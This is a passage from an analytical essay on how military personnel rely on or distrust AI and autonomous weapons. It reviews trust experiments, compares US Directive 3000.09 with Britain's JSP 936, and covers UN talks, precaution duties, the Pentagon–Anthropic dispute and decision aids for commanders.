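The quick check is meant to catch such errors, but it can detect only differences that the sensors pick up. A cardboard box and a concrete block may look the same to a sensor, although a robot can drive over only the box. Conlon's laboratory also helped the robot by tracking its position with cameras and identifying the obstacles with printed tags. An enemy would instead try to mislead the robot, and could in principle lead it off course without triggering a new estimate by sending false satellite-navigation signals that make it appear to be following its planned route.

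Israelsen and colleagues recommend checking a machine's predictions against what actually happens. One measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. The Air Force targeting program that was 90 percent confident but right only 25 percent of the time would score 0.61. If it had reported 25 percent confidence, it would have scored 0.19 without finding missiles any better. The Brier score therefore measures whether a machine's confidence is justified, not how well it does its task. It also requires a record of outcomes from the new conditions, which a unit will not have when the mission has just changed.

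Software can also check a robot's estimate of its own proficiency. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second assessment of whether that estimate is correct. This could flag some bad estimates, but probably not if both assessments depend on the same faulty sensor.

### How reliance varies with knowledge of AI

A supervisor's background may matter as much as the display. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to decide.

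In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. They also scored each participant's background in AI. The table shows the researchers' estimates of how often people changed their answers after advice from an algorithm.

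| Measure of background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as another Dunning-Kruger effect. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot are more discriminating.

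The rise at the lower end is better supported than the fall at the upper end. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. According to the published coefficients, the combined curve peaks at a background score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The 16 percent figure also seems to be the curve's value at a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At about 0.9, near the highest score in the sample, the curve gives roughly 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no background. The raw averages peak closer to the middle of the sample and so fit the theory better.

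A more basic problem is that changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. The analysis combines people who switched from wrong to right with people who switched from right to wrong, so it measures reliance rather than misuse or disuse. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, hardly better than guessing. Someone that bad at the task would be sensible to defer to an algorithm that had supposedly undergone extensive testing, even though the researchers had made its advice right or wrong at random. The algorithm also did not go from reliable to unreliable at some point that an alert participant could have noticed.

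Harder rounds made people about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after an algorithm's advice, and describing the algorithm as well tested added about 1.7 points. Each correct practice answer reduced switching by about one point, which suggests that how much people rely on a machine depends partly on how well they think they can do without it.

### West Point cadets and the public

Three years later, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, and separated good switches from bad ones. They compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a picture guide.

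| Share of rounds with an algorithm's advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer ("automation bias") | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch after correct advice ("algorithm aversion") | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The first row is good evidence that the cadets were less prone to misuse. The researchers estimated that, in rounds with wrong advice, 18 percent of the public and 8 percent of cadets would follow it, after adjusting for background and practice scores. The cadets also had more opportunities to make this mistake, because it requires starting with the right answer, and they answered 77 percent of practice rounds correctly, against 52 percent for the public.

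The second row is a much less convincing measure of disuse. It is based on 516 cadet rounds. The 236 cadets played five easy rounds each and received an algorithm's advice in about 44 percent of them, or about 519 rounds. The table therefore appears to include nearly every round with such advice, even those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the algorithm agree and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms. That would greatly inflate the figure and undermine the finding that aversion was far more common than bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that people who do not switch may simply be confident in their own answer.

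The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while the public hardly responded to the description. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better calibrated trust. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI are the likely reasons, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were all at one American academy in 2025, whereas the public sample came from nine countries in 2022. Background in AI did not predict automation bias once the researchers controlled for group, so general knowledge of AI is probably not the main reason.

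### Officers who approve what they do not trust

Senior officers face a different decision, because they often approve a system that other people will operate. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, to measure how much each feature matters. He found that a "tightly calibrated" set of technical, operational and oversight considerations shaped the officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions.

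This suggests that officers do not simply like or dislike AI. Higher Education Whisperer (2024), who heard one of Lushenko's talks, reports that military personnel were most comfortable with non-lethal AI and would trust lethal AI more if it protected their own troops. If that is right, the same officer might accept an automatic missile defence but hesitate over software that recommends targets. However, this is a second-hand summary, and the war-room experiment itself concerned strategic deliberation rather than targeting.

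Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers may approve systems they do not trust. In an article for Brookings, he writes that a capability can deliver less than it should when users do not trust it, for example because they take longer to approve targets. Procurement records would not show this form of disuse, because the force would own the system and officially use it. But the surveys measured attitudes, not misuse or disuse, and no officer had to respond to a system whose reliability changed during a task.

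*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, notes that people may rely on AI without trusting it, sometimes because they are obeying authority. A trust questionnaire would therefore be a poor predictor of what a lieutenant will do after a commander orders the unit to use the software.

### Israeli personnel and algorithm aversion

The largest military experiment found more evidence of disuse. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of real targeting software. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, rather than the automation bias that many people fear. Features that explained the software's recommendations reduced the aversion.

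An officer may have good reason to reject a strike that would kill many civilians, however accurate the software is, so refusing such a recommendation does not always show aversion to algorithms. The finding shows that aversion only if people would have accepted the same strike more readily from a human source. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes what appears to be the same project, led by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, and includes a comparison with traditional intelligence. The abstract does not mention any change in the software's reliability during the task.

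Explanations may not be a simple fix either. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. The "more thoughtful evaluations" reported in the Israeli study are encouraging, but less aversion is an improvement only if people do not also accept more bad targets.

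Other research also suggests that disuse is common. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance on AI more often than over-reliance, although context mattered a great deal. Horowitz and Kahn also cite earlier research showing that people distrust a system more after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. That reaction cannot easily explain the cadets' results, because they got the adviser only after the practice rounds and had little chance to see it fail. It is consistent with reports of Ukrainian units that may have dismissed guided drones after trying bad early versions.

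Abandoning a machine after one error is irrational only if conditions have stayed the same. Suppose a system is wrong 1 percent of the time in conditions it can handle and 50 percent of the time outside them. If there was a 0.1 percent chance that the mission had moved outside those conditions, a single error raises that chance to only about 5 percent, and the crew should normally keep using the system. If the chance was already 10 percent, perhaps because a new jammer had arrived, the same error raises it to about 85 percent. The crew would then be right to switch the system off, although the same behaviour would count as algorithm aversion in a laboratory task with stable conditions.

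### From the laboratory to a crew under attack

The laboratory task probably missed some misuse that would occur on a watch at sea or in a missile battery. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, the reward was a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points, and nobody had spent six hours watching an empty screen. The design also left out errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. The *Stark*'s crew faced that situation when they received no warning from their equipment.

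Advice in these experiments was also wrong about half the time, far more often than a force would accept in a real system. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A crew whose system has been right for months may therefore be more likely to miss its first failure than the cadets were to miss an error. Researchers use so many errors because they need enough cases to study. If the algorithm had been wrong once in 100 times, 236 cadets with five rounds of advice each would have seen only about 12 wrong recommendations in total.

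Time pressure probably increases reliance as well. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* reports that people depend more on AI under time pressure, which is consistent with the extra switching in Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds. But fear and confusion do not always make people rely on the machine, as the *Vincennes* crew showed when they disregarded the Aegis data. Stress may make people hold to what they already believe, so a crew that expects the machine to be right would rely on it too much (misuse), while a crew that expects an attack would disregard it (disuse).

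Most of these experiments also study one person and one recommendation at a time. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes how software affects people's responses to recommendations from how it increases the number and speed of attacks. The Israeli experiment provides evidence about the first effect but little about a headquarters trying to approve 1,000 targets in a day. Kahn and colleagues warn that an organisation's procedures can require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Soldiers who are averse to algorithms could still approve bad targets if their orders set too low a standard for approval.

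The missing experiment would put trained crews on a long watch with a system that is nearly always right, make it unreliable without warning, and later restore it. Researchers could then count the bad recommendations that crews accepted while the system was unreliable and the good ones they refused after it was restored. Even this experiment would be limited, because researchers could make the crews tired but could not ethically make them believe that a missile was about to kill them.

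## What US, British and international rules say when a mission changes

When a mission changes, an American crew must still follow the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main U.S. rule on autonomous weapons. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Patriot and Phalanx fit that description in automatic mode. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, as most guided drones in Ukraine do. The directive applies only to weapons, so it probably does not cover targeting software such as Maven, even though a bad recommendation from Maven can send a missile to the wrong building.

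### Keeping to the intended time and area

The directive requires testing, training and doctrine to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intend, and within any other relevant limits. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from its operator before continuing.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a missile launcher within 20 minutes, inside a square five kilometres on each side. When the time runs out, the drone must abandon the attack or request new orders, and if jamming has cut its radio link, it can only abandon the attack. The time limit is a crude but useful safeguard, because less can change in 20 minutes than in a day. An enemy can defeat the boundary more easily, by sending a false satellite-navigation signal. Neither limit would stop the attack if a bus pulled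 up beside the launcher after ten minutes.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could already be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres when the drones launch.

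The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a group. If the swarm starts searching for individual tanks, it is arguably selecting its own targets. The drones would then have become autonomous weapons in mid-flight without any change to their software, and the commander might need an approval that nobody had requested. Just Security adds that it is unclear who would be responsible if the swarm then broke the laws of war.

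Breaking off is a better default for an attacking drone than for a defensive weapon. The drone can often try again later, but if a ship's gun stopped firing because conditions had become unfamiliar, the ship's crew would be as exposed as the *Stark*'s was.

### An unchanged weapon on a new mission

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The main exemption is for supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or mass attacks. These weapons may target only objects, such as missiles, and not people. Patriot and Phalanx would normally qualify, so the two kinds of weapon with the longest record of trouble when missions change would not normally need this approval. Commanders must still make sure that nobody uses an exempt weapon outside the exemption without approval.

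A modified weapon needs a new review if it differs substantially from the version the officials approved. The U.S. Department of Defense lists five kinds of difference: the system's algorithms, intended missions, intended environments, intended targets and expected enemy countermeasures.

Officials might approve an autonomous drone for destroying air-defence radars in open desert, and a commander might then send it, unmodified, to a port city full of harbour radars and merchant ships. The environment would be new, and so would the objects the drone could mistake for a target. But the directive, read literally, would not require a new review, because the clause covers "modified versions", a parallel passage covers variants, and the drone is neither.

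The literal reading seems more natural because both passages in the directive begin with a changed weapon, but a broader reading is also reasonable. Four of the five listed differences concern the drone's use and surroundings rather than the machine, which would be odd if only a change to the machine mattered. The directive also says that a weapon needs no review if a previous approval covers it, and an approval for the desert arguably does not cover a port.

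The commander is still not free to send the drone. A separate paragraph requires combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in each region, to use these weapons consistently with their design, testing, operator training, doctrine and approval. The port mission would probably break that rule even though it triggered no review. A new enemy jammer is a harder case, because the commander might be using the weapon exactly as approved even though the assumptions behind the approval were no longer true.

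It is much less clear who would notice a change in mission. Before fielding, the senior officials must verify that someone is monitoring the weapon's environment, data and use for changes that could contribute to failures. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or environment that call for more testing. The directive does not say how often anyone should check, which officer in the field should report a change or how quickly a warning must reach the units. The officer planning the port mission would be the first to know of the change, but may never have seen the terms of the approval. Patriot units in Kuwait faced a similar problem when they were not warned about false missile tracks.

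The review clause also discourages retraining the drone for a new mission. If engineers retrain it to recognise harbour radars, they change its algorithms and may have to go back to the senior officials twice. The commander can send the old version without another review under the clause, even though it is more likely to make a mistake. Legal reviews have the same gap, because the directive requires them when the military buys or modifies a weapon but not when it gives the weapon a new job.

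Other provisions reduce the burden on the engineers. Only substantial differences count towards requiring a review, and a working group can advise on whether a weapon needs one. Before fielding, testers must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Later changes must be tested to check that critical safety features still work, using automated tools where feasible. It is a matter of judgement whether a patch like those Ukrainian programmers reportedly send out within days would count as substantial.

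The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the testing rules or the commander's duty to use the weapon as tested and approved. It can therefore help a force field a new weapon quickly, but it does little for a commander whose mission has just changed.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The update was due by early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported. No revised version appears to be public as of early December, and the memorandum did not itself cancel the 2023 text, which is still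 the best guide to American policy.

The memorandum suggests that a revision would probably reduce the amount of review. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and tells agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires rigorous testing, so it is not an order to drop the safeguards. But officials could easily treat the senior reviews before development and before fielding as barriers to remove.

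The White House defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That is a reasonable goal for engineers, who can often widen the range of conditions in which a system works. It would be dangerous for a commander to expect it when a mission changes, because every system fails in some conditions, and an officer cannot tell from the label "robust" which conditions those are.

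An annual review is better than the ten-year gap between the first directive, in 2012, and the current one. But it is still far too slow for a unit to learn anything from it about its present enemy, who in Ukraine may need only weeks to find a countermeasure.

Better wording will also achieve little if programmes do not follow it. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. According to officials, Pentagon weapons and projects with AI capabilities do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included systems for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage, both of which are sensitive to changes in enemy behaviour. The finding concerns AI guidelines in general, so it does not show that anyone broke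 Directive 3000.09.

### Britain's JSP 936

Britain takes a different approach in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It covers almost every kind of AI, including software that only supports decisions, so a British equivalent of Maven would have to comply. It centres on the operational design domain (ODD) that engineers write for each system. The ministry says that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its ODD, and that AI may make errors inside it too.

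Developers must therefore define the operating context and communicate it to operators and to risk owners, the people who answer for accepting a risk. Testers must try the system across the whole ODD, at its boundaries and in realistic edge cases, and demonstrate that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside it. Once the system is in use, someone must monitor the environment and the system's performance to check that the system is still operating within acceptable limits. If it behaves outside those limits, the force must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

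JSP 936 handles the port mission better than the American directive does. If a system's context of use changes, the ministry requires people to re-examine how they exert control over it and whether the lines of responsibility are still clear, even if nobody has modified the system. The American directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not define the phrase. Just Security reports that in 2016 American diplomats said this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the environment. That is sensible, but the right level may therefore change during a mission, and the directive does not clearly require anyone to reassess it.

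When the ministry buys a robotic or autonomous system designed for civilian use, its staff must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the system was designed for and those of military use. They must then test the AI so that they understand any drop in performance. Suppose a delivery robot recognises obstacles correctly 98 percent of the time on city streets and 70 percent of the time in smoke. Under this rule the army could still use it in smoke, but staff would have to find the drop in testing before soldiers used the robot there. Such testing would have been useful for Skydio's X2 drone, although that drone's radio followed an old military standard rather than a civilian one.

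The UK Ministry of Defence's rule on uncertainty is the most relevant to a mission already under way. The ministry accepts that a fast-changing environment may leave considerable uncertainty about how far people can depend on a system. The risk's owners must then understand that uncertainty and explain the resulting risks to everyone involved in operating the system. Had this rule applied to Patriot in 2003, a senior officer would have had to tell every battery that false missile tracks were appearing and that nobody knew why. That warning might have led Echo Battery's crew to check their target's speed before bringing a launcher to ready.

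An officer who hears that a system may or may not work in the present jamming still has to decide whether to keep using it, and JSP 936 gives no threshold for stopping or continuing. It does tell developers to consider in advance whether a system that leaves its ODD should "fail safe" (shut down) or "fail operational" (keep working as well as it can). This matters for a ship's missile defence, where shutting down may be more dangerous than continuing.

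The rules also say that training should help users judge how far to trust a system under different conditions, and should include unusual cases that force them back to older ways of working. If AI advises an operator, the ministry says that people should identify alternative sources of information, which the reviewers of the Minab target needed.

The two sets of rules compare as follows.

| | US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | British JSP 936 (2024) |
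|---|---|---|
| Software that only recommends targets | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Limits on use | Time, area and other limits that match the commander's intentions, plus the approved and tested uses | The approved ODD |
| Unmodified system in a new context | Probably no new senior review, but the commander must keep to approved use | People must re-examine control and responsibility |
| Monitoring | The service that owns the weapon, with no stated frequency | At a "contextually appropriate rate" |
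| Leaving the limits | End the engagement or ask the operator | Behave safely, as shown in earlier tests |
| Way around the rules | Waiver for urgent military need | Tailoring, with an assessment of the added risk |

JSP 936 looks better on paper partly because it is more aspirational. Its cover note calls it in many ways an "ideal end state", since many supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. Systems already in service need to comply only as far as possible. Monitoring at a "contextually appropriate rate" could mean every second or every month, and a commander in a hurry might choose monthly. The ministry promised to review the document at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

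### The talks at the United Nations

International talks on autonomous weapons have produced much less detail. Just Security traces them to 2013, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons, agreed to discuss the subject. A group of government experts has met regularly since then. In 2023 the United Nations called for a binding agreement by 2026 prohibiting fully autonomous weapons, but in 2025 states still disagreed about the draft text, including how to define these weapons.

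The experts agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target such a weapon can attack, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The American directive also includes time and area. Target type and scale are useful additions, because a weapon that stays inside its permitted area for 20 minutes can still do great harm if it attacks everything it finds there. But a limit on target type would not have solved the problem in the port if the permitted type was "radar" and the drone could not tell a harbour radar from a military one.

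Whoever sets these limits also has to know the current situation. An area that a planner approved because it had no civilians in the morning may have civilians in it by the afternoon, and a weapon that stays within the boundary will still attack there. The phrase "when necessary" leaves states to decide when any limit applies.

The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement, and a new protocol binds only the states that later accept it. National rules will therefore probably matter more to a commander over the next few years than anything the conference could adopt.

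### Whether failing to use a system counts as a risk

Nearly all of these provisions guard against misuse. The clearest exception in the American directive is its glossary entry on minimising failure, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives". The entry adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. By that standard, the restrictions on Patriot after April 2003 went too far if they left batteries unable to stop a missile in time.

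The directive does not turn this idea into a procedure. It requires testing whether a weapon might hit the wrong target and monitoring changes that might make this more likely. Commanders must include such weapons in their planning, but only "as appropriate". The directive does not require anyone to record when a crew leaves a working system off, or to tell units when a system that used to fail works again. An army could follow it fully and still leave an improved drone unused because of its predecessor's poor record.

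In Britain, the foreword to JSP 936 names "misuse or disuse" among the risks of AI. The rules that follow don't use the word "disuse" again, though they touch on the idea. The Ministry of Defence warns that holding AI to the standard of correctness expected of traditional software could sacrifice its benefits unnecessarily. It also lets developers argue that AI adds no more risk than the technology or human decision-making it replaces. This is the right comparison for identifying disuse, but developers make it when seeking approval for a system, and a captain later deciding whether to switch that system on has no duty to repeat it.

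The White House memorandum treats slow adoption as a danger. Its remedies are faster purchasing and wider access to AI models, but these would not have helped the *Hanit*, which already had missile defence on board.

The laws of war may impose a stronger duty. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. Britain is a party to the Protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions. If two weapons would achieve the same military result and one would probably kill fewer civilians, the commander should choose that one unless there is a good practical reason not to. The rule does not exclude autonomous weapons, so CNA suggests that using them might become a feasible precaution.

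The argument has some force even when conditions are uncertain. Suppose an artillery barrage on a launcher would kill three civilians on average. A guided drone would kill 0.5 on average in the conditions its testers tried, and four outside them. If *p* is the chance that the mission has moved outside those conditions, the drone's expected toll is:

0.5(1 − *p*) + 4*p*

This stays below three until *p* reaches about 71 percent. A commander who rejected the drone just because conditions might have changed would usually be choosing the more dangerous weapon.

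Those numbers are invented, and real commanders rarely have them. A decision's legality depends on the information reasonably available at the time. When a mission changes, the drone's old error rate is no longer good evidence, and nobody has had time to measure the new one. A commander may know the effects of artillery fairly well but have almost no idea what the drone will do in the port. Choosing the known weapon could then be reasonable, although it would be hard to justify if that weapon was clearly terrible.

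Another objection is that "feasible" allows for scarcity, so a force may save a few precise weapons for a target in a crowded street. Waiting may also be better than using either weapon if the launcher is not about to fire. And a weapon that kills fewer civilians per strike may encourage more strikes. If it halves civilian deaths per strike but commanders strike three times as often, total civilian deaths rise by half, even though each strike looks more careful than before.

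Even with these objections, a force probably breaches the duty to take precautions if it refuses the more precise system out of habit when it has that system ready, has evidence that it works in the present conditions and would lose nothing important by using it. Few commanders will have that evidence soon after a mission changes. The duty also protects civilians rather than a commander's own troops, so it would not have required the officers of the *Stark* or the *Hanit* to switch on their defences.

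Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This is close to the American requirement that a weapon end an engagement it cannot complete as intended, but it depends on somebody noticing the change. A drone that has lost its link cannot receive an order to stop, so a commander who expects jamming has to do much of the assessment of the target and expected harm before launch.

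### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also set limits on a system's use. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over several issues, including Anthropic's wish to exclude the use of its language model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. The dispute became a legal battle. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many people see part of the June memorandum as a response to the dispute.

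The White House told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. They can make exceptions for up to a year.

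There is a good case for letting a supplier set some limits, because its engineers may know better than anyone how a model was trained and where it fails. Directive 3000.09 itself restricts a weapon to tested and approved uses. If Anthropic believed that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets alone, excluding that use was a way to prevent misuse. A customer eager to adopt the technology might not have set that limit itself.

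But a supplier is badly placed to judge a particular mission. Anthropic's chief executive did not know whether Claude had played any role at Minab, and a company that cannot see how the military uses its product cannot tell when a mission has moved outside or back inside the conditions where the product works. Contract terms are also very hard to change during a battle. If a mass attack made human approval too slow, a commander could switch a Patriot battery to automatic but could not renegotiate a licence. This restriction probably did little harm in practice, because a language model would be an odd choice for a defence with six seconds to fire.

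The memorandum gives the decision to the chain of command, which at least knows the mission. This removes a possible cause of disuse but also one check on misuse, so government testing has to be good enough to make up for the loss of the supplier's knowledge. The provision on modifications is easier to defend. If a company could change a model overnight without telling anyone, a unit might begin the next day's mission with a system whose earlier test results no longer applied.

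## Proposals for helping commanders decide in the field

Binding rules are little practical help to an officer whose mission has just changed. Several writers have proposed tools that might help, and the invented mission below shows how each would work.

A captain has approval to use autonomous drones against enemy rocket launchers in open farmland. The drones can find and attack a launcher without a radio link. A launcher they have been following drives into a small town, and intelligence officers expect it to fire on a friendly base within the hour. The enemy is jamming radio links around the town. Many residents have left, but nobody knows how many remain. The captain can send in the autonomous drones, send piloted drones that may lose their links, ask for artillery, or let the launcher go. Sending in the autonomous drones would probably break the American rule that commanders keep to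 a weapon's approved uses, so the captain would need someone with the authority to widen the approval.

### Asking the right questions in an hour

*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, by the CNA researchers Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), lists 565 questions to ask before using an autonomous system. The researchers collected 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, removed duplicates and anything that nobody could measure or test, and turned the rest into questions under 13 headings. Engineers could rewrite the questions as contract requirements, and commanders could use them as a checklist before an operation. If an answer reveals a risk, the commander can reduce it, accept it or leave the system unused.

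Three of the researchers' questions fit the captain's mission closely. The first, on necessity, is "Can the contemplated operation be executed with a non-autonomous alternative?" Artillery might destroy the launcher, but it would probably endanger more residents. The second, on the degree of autonomy, is "Can the degree of IAS [intelligent autonomous system] autonomy be adjusted?" Requiring a person's approval for attacks inside the town would solve much of the problem if the jamming did not block the approval. The third, on duration and extent, concerns a target that leaves the area where somebody verified it: "can the IAS still engage, or does it immediately cease action?" The captain needed to know that before launching the drones.

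Nobody could work through all 565 questions on the list in an hour, which allows about six seconds for each. Even answering only the nearly 80 questions under necessity, degree of autonomy, and duration and extent would leave about 45 seconds for each. Some questions would take months of testing to answer, such as whether the system can tell civilians from fighters as well as the alternative can.

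Stumborg and colleagues accept that using every question is impractical. They expect military lawyers, advised by technical and operational experts, to select the relevant ones, ideally long before an operation. The researchers did not rank the questions because each question's importance depends on the situation. An unranked list is reasonable for a reference work, but the captain's staff would have to select questions under pressure unless somebody had already prepared a short list for targets that enter towns.

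An article in The Cove offers a much shorter script of five questions for a legal officer to ask when software has recommended a target and the commander has 90 seconds to decide. One is whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, which would have been useful to ask about the school in Minab. But the legal officer in the article's scenario has only 30 seconds to give advice. That allows six seconds a question, about the same as going through CNA's full list in an hour, so a short script helps only if somebody has already gathered the answers.

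Both lists mainly guard against misuse. CNA's may increase disuse, because a cautious officer can treat any unanswered question as a reason to hold back, and because the researchers favour the non-autonomous system when the two perform similarly. They do ask whether autonomy could save lives, and note that not using a system can create its own risks. They checked the list by asking Department of Defense experts for comments, which is a good way to find missing questions but does not test whether commanders make better decisions with the list.

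### Who may give permission

Somebody also needs the authority to act on the answers. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, recommends four things that the Pentagon should settle before units use autonomous weapons:

- **Certification:** Operators and planners would earn a qualification through coursework and graded simulated missions.
- **Authority:** Orders would state which level of command may release each type of weapon.
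- **Restrictions:** Staff would set flight paths, attack areas, permitted targets and how long a weapon may operate without human contact.
- **Accountability:** Investigators would examine unintended attacks and share what they learned, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

Deveraux argues that people control an autonomous weapon by designing it, giving it a mission, and choosing when and where to use it. In Deveraux's view, if a certified staff has planned a lawful attack, that planning should count as the "appropriate" human judgement that Directive 3000.09 requires. This is a sensible answer to a vague rule, but it does not cover the captain's new problem. The staff planned an attack on farmland, so their judgement about civilians does not apply to the town. They would have to plan again unless they had already planned for the town.

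Restrictions might settle the captain's decision quickly. Deveraux suggests that the Pentagon could limit the use of these weapons over dense urban centres and forbid attacks on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones, which could include the many rocket launchers built on trucks. Either rule could force the captain to find another weapon or let the launcher go. That would prevent a mistaken strike in a crowded street, but it would also protect a launcher even when no civilians were nearby. Deveraux recognises this drawback and would leave most restrictions to the staff planning each operation.

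Who has the authority to release a system matters just as much when there is only an hour. If three headquarters each took 15 minutes to consider the request, the captain would have 15 minutes left. Deveraux warns that keeping release authority at the highest levels would turn "a tactical tool into a strategic weapon", and suggests that brigades or even battalions could release the less controversial systems. This would reduce the kind of disuse that the Air Force's restrictions on Patriot caused in 2003. It might also increase misuse, because a battalion may not know what a higher headquarters knows about refugees or friendly troops nearby.

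Deveraux tries out the framework on invented missions rather than in an exercise, but also describes past weapons that offer some indirect evidence. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army fired artillery shells that each released two submunitions on parachutes. Each submunition searched an area about 150 metres across for a vehicle and attacked it without further human input. Together they destroyed nearly 50 vehicles. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, which could search a much wider area, passed its tests but never entered service. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, attributes this to leaders' fear that a larger search area or longer flight time would lead to unintended attacks. The two cases suggest that commanders accept autonomy more readily in a small area. Whether the fear was justified is unclear from these cases, since the second weapon never saw combat.

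### Putting the limits on a map

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, Michael Carey proposes that commanders divide the whole battlefield into areas, rate the risk in each and limit how much a drone may do there without a person. Each limit would expire at a stated time. Testers would separately rate each type of drone for the tasks it can do reliably, so a highly rated drone could do more in a risky area than a poorly rated one.

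The captain's map might look like this.

| Area | What the drones may do | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland | Find and attack launchers on their own | 15:00 |
| Town | Attack only if a person approves | 15:00 |
| Hospital and nearby streets | Fly past but never attack | 15:00 |

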